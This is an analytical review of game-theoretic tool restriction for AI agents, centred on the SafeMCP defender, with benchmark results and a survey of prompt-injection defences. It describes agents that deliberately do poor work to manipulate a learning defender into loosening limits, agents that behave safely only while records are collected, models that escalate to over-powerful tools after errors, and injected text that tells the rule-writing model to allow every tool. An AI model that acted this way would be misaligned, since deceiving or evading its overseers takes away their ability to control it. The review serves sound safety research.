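If the defender can only keep or remove the whole tool, it has to allow either all three actions or only the report. A defender that trusts its prediction allows all three, because it expects the agent to open the port. But the agent prefers opening the port by only 0.1, and if the prediction is off by that much, the defender's payoff falls from 8 to −92.1. A robust defender allows only the report and settles for a payoff of 3.

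If the designer splits the tool, the defender can allow just the port and the report. Both are safe, so an agent that chooses badly is less useful but can't cause a breach. The defender needs to know how large the agent's errors might be only when it leaves a dangerous action available because it predicts that the agent will choose something else.

A leader that can randomise can protect itself while giving up less payoff. In the first section's 2×2 game, the leader played a with probability p, and p = 0.49 gave it 2.49 if the follower chose d. The follower then gets 0.51 from d and 0.49 from c. If it gives up this 0.02 and plays c, the leader gets only 0.49. If the leader lowers p to 0.45, the follower would have to give up 0.1 to play c, and the leader gets 2.45 when the follower plays d. The leader therefore gives up only 0.05 of its ideal payoff of 2.5 to tolerate any error smaller than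 0.1.

Gan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that for each of the follower's actions, the leader has a strategy that makes the follower prefer that action to any other by at least Δ. If no payoff is negative and δ is smaller than Δ, the leader loses at most a fraction δ/Δ of its payoff by planning for errors of up to δ. This guarantee doesn't cover the manage_firewall example, because no choice about the whole tool can increase the port's lead over disabling the firewall. Finding even a close approximation of the robust strategy is NP-hard in general.

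Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) show in *Pure or Unstable* that this fragility is common when leaders randomise. For almost all possible payoffs, the follower has only one best response if the leader's best commitment is a single action, but if it is a lottery, the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. SafeMCP commits to one tool list at a time, so exact ties should be rare, but this result doesn't rule out near-ties like the one between 8 and 7.9.

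When there are several followers, the leader may not know the outcome even if each one responds perfectly, because the followers can settle on different equilibria. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) therefore has the leader plan for the worst of these equilibria. A defender that restricts a team of agents could face the same problem.

### An agent that shapes what the defender learns

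A follower may also choose a worse response to influence what the leader does later. Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, study a leader that learns by trial and error which of its actions gives it the highest payoff. (In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs can agree, conflict or do some of each.) Here is their example, with the leader's two actions renamed as tool lists. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the agent's.

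| | Agent gives response 1 | Agent gives response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow tool list** | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| **Wide tool list** | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

An agent that always gives its best response chooses response 1 in both rows. The defender earns 0.3 with the narrow list and 0.2 with the wide one, so it learns to offer the narrow list.

A manipulative agent gives response 2 whenever the list is narrow, for example by doing a poor job. This lowers its own payoff from 0.1 to 0.05, but it also leaves the defender with only 0.1. The defender therefore learns to offer the wide list, where it earns 0.2 and the agent earns 1. Each round with the wide list gives the agent 0.9 more than the honest outcome, which offsets its losses from 18 rounds of deliberately poor work.

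Yu and Chen give a general method for an agent that knows both players' payoffs. The agent picks the outcome it wants most and plans to answer any other leader action with the response that hurts the leader most. If the leader would still prefer another action, the agent tries its next favourite outcome. In the long run, the agent never earns less this way than by responding honestly. In a simulated game with five actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 1, the method raised the agent's average payoff by about 0.22.

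When the players share a payoff, the agent gains nothing by manipulating the leader, because the leader's best choice and an honest response already produce the highest payoff in the table. Manipulation could still help the agent under the looser kind of cooperation in SafeMCP, because an agent whose only goal is to finish its task may benefit from a wider tool list.

In Yu and Chen's model, an agent that sees only its own payoffs also does best to respond honestly, because it can't work out how to mislead the defender. But hiding the defender's payoffs may not be enough to keep an agent honest. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that a follower can learn the best manipulation by pretending to have various preferences and watching how the leader's commitment changes. The number of trials it needs grows only moderately with the size of the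 game. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that a follower can compute nearly optimal false payoffs to present to a leader that learns from its responses.

### What retraining on the agent's behaviour assumes

Wang and colleagues train SafeMCP on simulated tasks before deployment, so the agents it later restricts can't influence its training by faking their preferences. Equation 1 also leaves out the agent's payoffs, so false preferences wouldn't change an exactly computed Φ*. The problem would arise if a developer retrained the defender on records of the agents' work.

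A developer who removes a restriction on a tool because an agent has used it safely has to assume that the agent's past use is a fair sample of its future use. Suppose an agent has used a tool 300 times without harm. If each use carried a risk of 1% or more, the chance of such a record would be below 5%. This seems to justify removing the restriction if harm is an accident that is equally likely each time, but an agent that avoided harm only while the defender was collecting records would produce the same 300 results.

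The developer would also have to assume that the agent has nothing to gain from what the defender learns, or won't act on that incentive. This assumption could fail even if the agent never plans to deceive the defender. If a developer trains the agent by reinforcement learning while the defender is adapting to it, the training may favour whatever behaviour leads to looser limits. When Anthropic added a monitor to its training environments, it accounted for a similar risk by modifying the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

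Records can also be misleading even when nobody intends to deceive. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure in a model during limited internal use that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. Anthropic likewise reports finding more severe misalignment than its pre-release audits had indicated.

A more cautious developer could use records of an agent's behaviour to tighten the limits but never to loosen them. Before returning a tool to the allowed set, the developer would test the tool in a resettable environment, with inputs that the agent didn't choose. An agent could still get a useful tool removed by behaving badly with it, but it couldn't obtain a dangerous one just by building up a clean record.

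## What have experiments with restricted agents shown?

Wang and colleagues tested SafeMCP on four collections of simulated tasks. Such a test has to measure usefulness as well as safety, because a defender can prevent all harm by blocking every call. Qwen3Guard, one of the guardrails in their comparison, came close to doing this. When it checked each step of an agent running on Llama 3.1, the agent scored 1.00 for safety and 0.00 for usefulness on PowerSeeking Bench.

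### What the scores measure

Wang and colleagues built their own benchmark, PowerSeeking Bench, which contains 112 prompts. Each prompt combines standing instructions to put results first with a request that runs into an obstacle. In one, the user wants to pay a researcher secretly in Monero, a hard-to-trace cryptocurrency, because the finance department can't make anonymous payments. The safety score is the share of runs in which the agent avoids the harmful action the prompt encourages. The utility score is the share in which it follows an approved alternative, such as reporting the obstacle.

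ToolEmu's 144 tasks have vague or incomplete instructions, and GPT-4o simulates the results of the tool calls. The safety score is the share of runs that contain no uncaught risk. Wang and colleagues measure utility as the share of safe runs in which the agent completes the task.

Each request in AgentHarm, harmful or harmless, comes with a checklist of tool calls. The harmful score is the average share of the checklist that the agent completes for harmful requests, so lower is better. The benign score is the same measure for harmless requests. Agent-SafetyBench covers eight kinds of harm, and Wang and colleagues report only safety results for it.

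### SafeMCP's results

The next table gives the scores on the two tests that report safety and utility as shares of runs.

| Test | Agent | Safety, no defence | Safety, SafeMCP | Utility, no defence | Utility, SafeMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerSeeking Bench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| PowerSeeking Bench | Gemini Flash | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| PowerSeeking Bench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
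| ToolEmu | GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| ToolEmu | GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| ToolEmu | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| ToolEmu | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

(The paper identifies the Gemini model as 2.0 Flash in one place and 2.5 Flash in another.)

Safety rose for every agent, and utility also rose on PowerSeeking Bench. This is consistent with the result that a perfect optimiser can't gain from having fewer actions, because the utility score isn't the agent's reward. The score rises when the agent takes the approved route, which is more likely once the forbidden route is gone. Still, GPT-4o-mini took the approved route in only 35% of runs and caused harm in 8%, so it did neither in at least 57%.

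On ToolEmu, utility fell slightly or stayed the same for three of the agents. GPT-4o completed about four fewer of the 144 tasks, which could easily be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed about 17 fewer, which is less likely to be chance. The price of safety, the utility an agent loses when the defender removes only dangerous actions, probably doesn't explain this drop. Since utility counts only safe runs, most of the tasks Claude completed without a defence must have had a safe solution. Either SafeMCP removed actions those solutions needed, or Claude adapted badly to the shorter lists of actions.

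Wang and colleagues also combine the two figures in a "Libra" score, which measures how close an agent comes to 1.00 on both:

Libra = 1 − √([(1 − safety)² + (1 − utility)²]/2)

By this measure, SafeMCP barely improves Claude's score on ToolEmu (0.59 instead of 0.58), because the lost utility cancels out most of the added safety. A defender that blocks everything, with a safety score of 1 and a utility score of 0, still gets 0.29, slightly more than GPT-4o-mini gets on ToolEmu with no defence (0.28). How much utility is worth giving up for safety depends on how bad the harm would be, but the formula fixes that trade-off in advance.

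The choice is clearest on AgentHarm, where the agent in these results was GPT-4o:

| Defence | Harmful score | Harmful requests fully carried out | Benign score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.51 | 34% | 0.79 | 0% |
| SafeMCP | 0.17 | 5% | 0.76 | 1% |
| RL-Guard | 0.36 | 26% | 0.76 | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.02 | 1% | 0.60 | 31% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.00 | 0% | 0.29 | 68% |

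SafeMCP kept nearly all of GPT-4o's usefulness but let it fully carry out about nine of the 176 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a general filter for harmful content, stopped almost all of them but also refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. An operator who fears a single catastrophe might therefore prefer Llama Guard 3, but SafeMCP would suit one who mainly wants fewer accidents.

On Agent-SafetyBench, which was not used to train SafeMCP, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's average safety from 31.2% to 77.6%. The better of the two rival guardrails reached 42.8%. SafeMCP did worst on actions that make a system or service unavailable, where safety rose from 2% to 48%. Without a utility score, however, we can't tell whether these gains came from good judgement or excessive blocking.

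### Which parts of the training matter

Wang and colleagues trained several versions of SafeMCP with one part missing and tested them with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Version | AgentHarm, harmful score | AgentHarm, benign score | ToolEmu, safety | ToolEmu, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| no training in predicting states and dangers | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
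| no reinforcement learning | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| all-or-nothing reward for the list of withheld tools | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

Without the prediction training, the defender allowed more harm and the agent did less useful work. This fits the idea that a defender needs to know the consequences of actions to tell harmful uses of a tool from harmless ones.

The all-or-nothing reward treats a list with one mistake as a total failure. On AgentHarm, the defender trained this way allowed exactly as much harm as the complete version but lowered the benign score by a further 0.10. This extra loss brought no measurable gain in safety, so it looks like over-filtering.

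None of these versions switches off the tool filter while keeping the check on individual calls, or the reverse. Their results support the training method but don't show whether restricting the agent before it chooses helps.

### How reliable the measurements are

GPT-4o judged the runs. When Wang and colleagues rescored ToolEmu and AgentHarm with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the safety, utility, harmful and benign scores changed by at most 0.03. Two of the paper's authors also scored 144 ToolEmu cases by hand. They agreed with GPT-4o on safety in 98% of cases (all but three), but chance alone would produce about 94% agreement because nearly all the cases had the same label. On utility, they disagreed with GPT-4o in 17 cases. That is about the number of tasks that Claude lost under SafeMCP, though errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out. The paper reports no similar check on the scoring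 of PowerSeeking Bench.

The prompt that the paper labels as ToolEmu's safety evaluator also mistakenly contains instructions for rating helpfulness, like the utility prompt. This may be only a copying error, but it means readers can't see how the judge decided which runs were safe.

The ToolEmu comparison didn't test SafeMCP and the other guardrails in the same way. Wang and colleagues ran SafeMCP live with the agent, along with RL-Guard, which makes the agent propose another action if one looks unsafe. For the other guardrails, they recorded runs without any defence and measured which runs each guardrail would have stopped. Using recorded runs is reasonable for a guardrail that ends the task, because it changes nothing before that point. But a guardrail can also return an error and let the agent try again, as SafeMCP does when it blocks a call, and the recorded runs didn't allow for this.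 Wang and colleagues also removed the hints that RL-Guard normally gives an agent after rejecting an action. They did this to keep every defence outside the agent's reasoning, but it may have made RL-Guard look less useful than it is.

SafeMCP reduced the agent's calls to its language model on ToolEmu from 584 to 382, and the total cost from $2.42 to $1.50, including about two cents for running SafeMCP. Wang and colleagues attribute the saving to dangerous paths that the agent no longer explores, but an agent that gives up early also makes fewer calls. Comparing calls on tasks that the agent completed both with and without SafeMCP would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper gives only totals.

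SafeMCP also had an advantage on ToolEmu and AgentHarm because its training data used tools from both, although the data contained hardly any of the wording of their test instructions. Agent-SafetyBench is therefore a better guide to how SafeMCP would handle a new server.

The agents, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all date from 2024 and are old by current standards. Wang and colleagues published their paper in the July 2026 proceedings of ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, and released their code and data. As of early October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication.

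### Whether safety depended on the agent

A defender that computed Φ* exactly and enforced it would give every agent a perfect safety score. On ToolEmu, the scores with SafeMCP ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 0.85 for Llama 3.1, though the defender and the tasks were the same. The filter therefore missed some unsafe actions, and some agents took these more often than others. Claude was the safest of the four with no defence but came third with SafeMCP. It also completed far more tasks than the others, so it may have had more opportunities to take unsafe actions that the filter missed.

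On AgentHarm, by contrast, the harmful scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 with SafeMCP were almost equal, at 0.17, 0.19 and 0.18. These remaining scores can't come mainly from harmless steps, because Wang and colleagues judged only 16 of the 652 tool calls on the harmful checklists to be acceptable.

The results on harmful requests are also the paper's best evidence that limits work even when the agent and the defender don't share goals. An agent that follows these requests works against the defender, so shared goals can't explain the fall from 0.51 to 0.17. But a model that obeys a harmful request isn't necessarily trying to get round its restrictions, so a hostile agent would be a stronger test.

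To isolate the effect of the agent's willingness to accept limits, researchers would have to keep the defender and the tasks fixed and change only the agent's attitude. One set of instructions could tell it to work with the tools it has, and another to look for ways around any restriction. The standing instructions in PowerSeeking Bench all encourage rule-breaking, with no neutral versions for comparison. An agent that misbehaves there may be inclined to seek power or may just be following instructions.

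Wang and colleagues left GPT-4o out of PowerSeeking Bench because it often refused to seek power even when the instructions encouraged it to. This made sense for testing the filter, since a well-behaved agent takes few actions that need filtering. But excluding GPT-4o also removed the agent that most resembled the cooperative follower in their model.

### Whether current models hold back by themselves

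*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring an agent's own restraint. The team, two of whose members also worked on SafeMCP, gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with six tools, any of which could do the job. Three tools were narrow and three had more power than the task needed. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent could use a tool that only read the calendar or one that also opened the user's emails and files. The narrow tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the agent could retry, switch to another narrow tool or turn to a broad one.

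Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks while an untried narrow one was still available. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9% of tasks, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. Even the restrained models used broad tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

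A filter that removed the broad tools would have prevented all of this without making any task impossible. The experiment had no such filter, so it doesn't show how these models react to one. But it does suggest a difficulty for the cooperative model, because a defender that refuses calls puts obstacles in the agent's way, and obstacles led GPT-5.2 to turn to more powerful tools. An agent might still respect a refusal even if it works around a lost connection.

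Yang and colleagues found that asking the models to prefer narrow tools had limited effect once errors occurred. Training them further on such choices worked much better and largely preserved their general abilities. A developer can therefore improve the follower as well as restrict it, which matters most where the filter has gaps.

### Restricting tools against planted instructions

Most other experiments with restricted agents concern prompt injection. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 97 tasks in email, messaging, travel and banking, with 629 combinations of a task and an attack. One defence tested was a simple tool filter. GPT-4o lists the tools it will need before it reads any outside material, and the software removes the rest. This commitment still binds the model if an attacker's text later changes its goal.

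The filter reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. It worked well because many tasks only require reading, such as summarising emails, while the attacks require writing, such as sending an email. In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools needed for the task were also enough to carry out the attack, so blocking whole tools could not have stopped the attack without also preventing the task. The method also fails when the agent can't identify in advance which tools it will need.

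Later tests suggest that the filter can stop agents from completing many tasks. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that it cut the attack success rate to 0.79%, but agents completed only 18.8% of tasks while under attack. Some of these failures may come from the benchmark. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information that the task requires. In one, the planted text replaces the details of a bill that the user wants to pay, so the agent couldn't complete the task under any defence. This flaw probably doesn't explain most of the failures, because GPT-4o with no defence still completed about 61% of tasks under attack in the same paper, though the two sets of runs may not be fully comparable.

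*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits individual tool calls. A language model writes rules from the user's request and revises them after each tool result. Suppose the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, and the list says to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. By the time the agent reads it, Progent's rules allow Slack messages to the user's own account but no emails. Progent refuses the call to forward the inbox and returns an error, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

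The planted text could also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that compares sets of rules exactly, to check every revision. If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, a new set of rules P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any revision that would allow new calls needs someone's approval, but a revision that only removes calls does not. Unlike equation 1, this condition doesn't require the allowed calls to be safe. If the initial rules permit a dangerous call, the condition is still met and the call goes through.

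With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, another set of prompt-injection tests, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that Progent preserved the agent's usefulness on both. They excluded two of AgentDojo's attacks as unrealistic and corrected the results for another by hand. The much higher figure for Progent in Luo and colleagues' comparison with PRISM counted any high-risk action.

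These results come from a setting that automatically approves every expansion of the rules. Refusing every expansion made attacks rarer, and having a person review the rules stopped all attacks. Only 6% of revisions needed approval, so such reviews need not take much time. Keeping the initial rules fixed made the agent less secure and less useful than approving revisions automatically. This is some evidence for adjusting the set of allowed actions during a task, as SafeMCP does, though Progent bases its changes on the content of tool results, not on a forecast of danger.

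Shi and colleagues also tried attacks designed to defeat Progent, including planted text that told the rule-writing model to allow every tool. These raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) still warns that planted text in a tool result could loosen the rules, and that Progent's guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete. It adds that Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't stop an attacker from making the agent give the user false information.

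Newer models resist more attacks without help, but restrictions still reduce the number that succeed. Progent cut the share of AgentDojo's attacks that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tests a defence against attacks that leave the tool unchanged and alter one of its inputs, such as the recipient of a payment. Filters on whole tools miss these attacks. The software derives permissions from the user's request and records which sources each input may come from. With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, it reduced successful attacks from 21.2% to zero and lowered task success without attacks by only 2.0 percentage points.

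*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) combines a filter for usefulness with one for risk. The software shows the agent a high-risk tool only if the tool lies on the shortest path to the goal and a trusted source has authorised its use. For example, an agent might see the email tool only after a verified check of the recipient.

In a controlled benchmark where agents couldn't call hidden tools, the method eliminated the high-risk calls that injected text was meant to trigger, and agents could still complete tasks that required authorisation. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed the same pattern. The defence failed when Iyer and Suresh Babu let attackers forge the authorisation in the injected text. It also offers no protection once a tool has been properly authorised, since an attacker can then try to change the recipient or the message.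 An exact Φ* would have to rule out calls altered in this way too.
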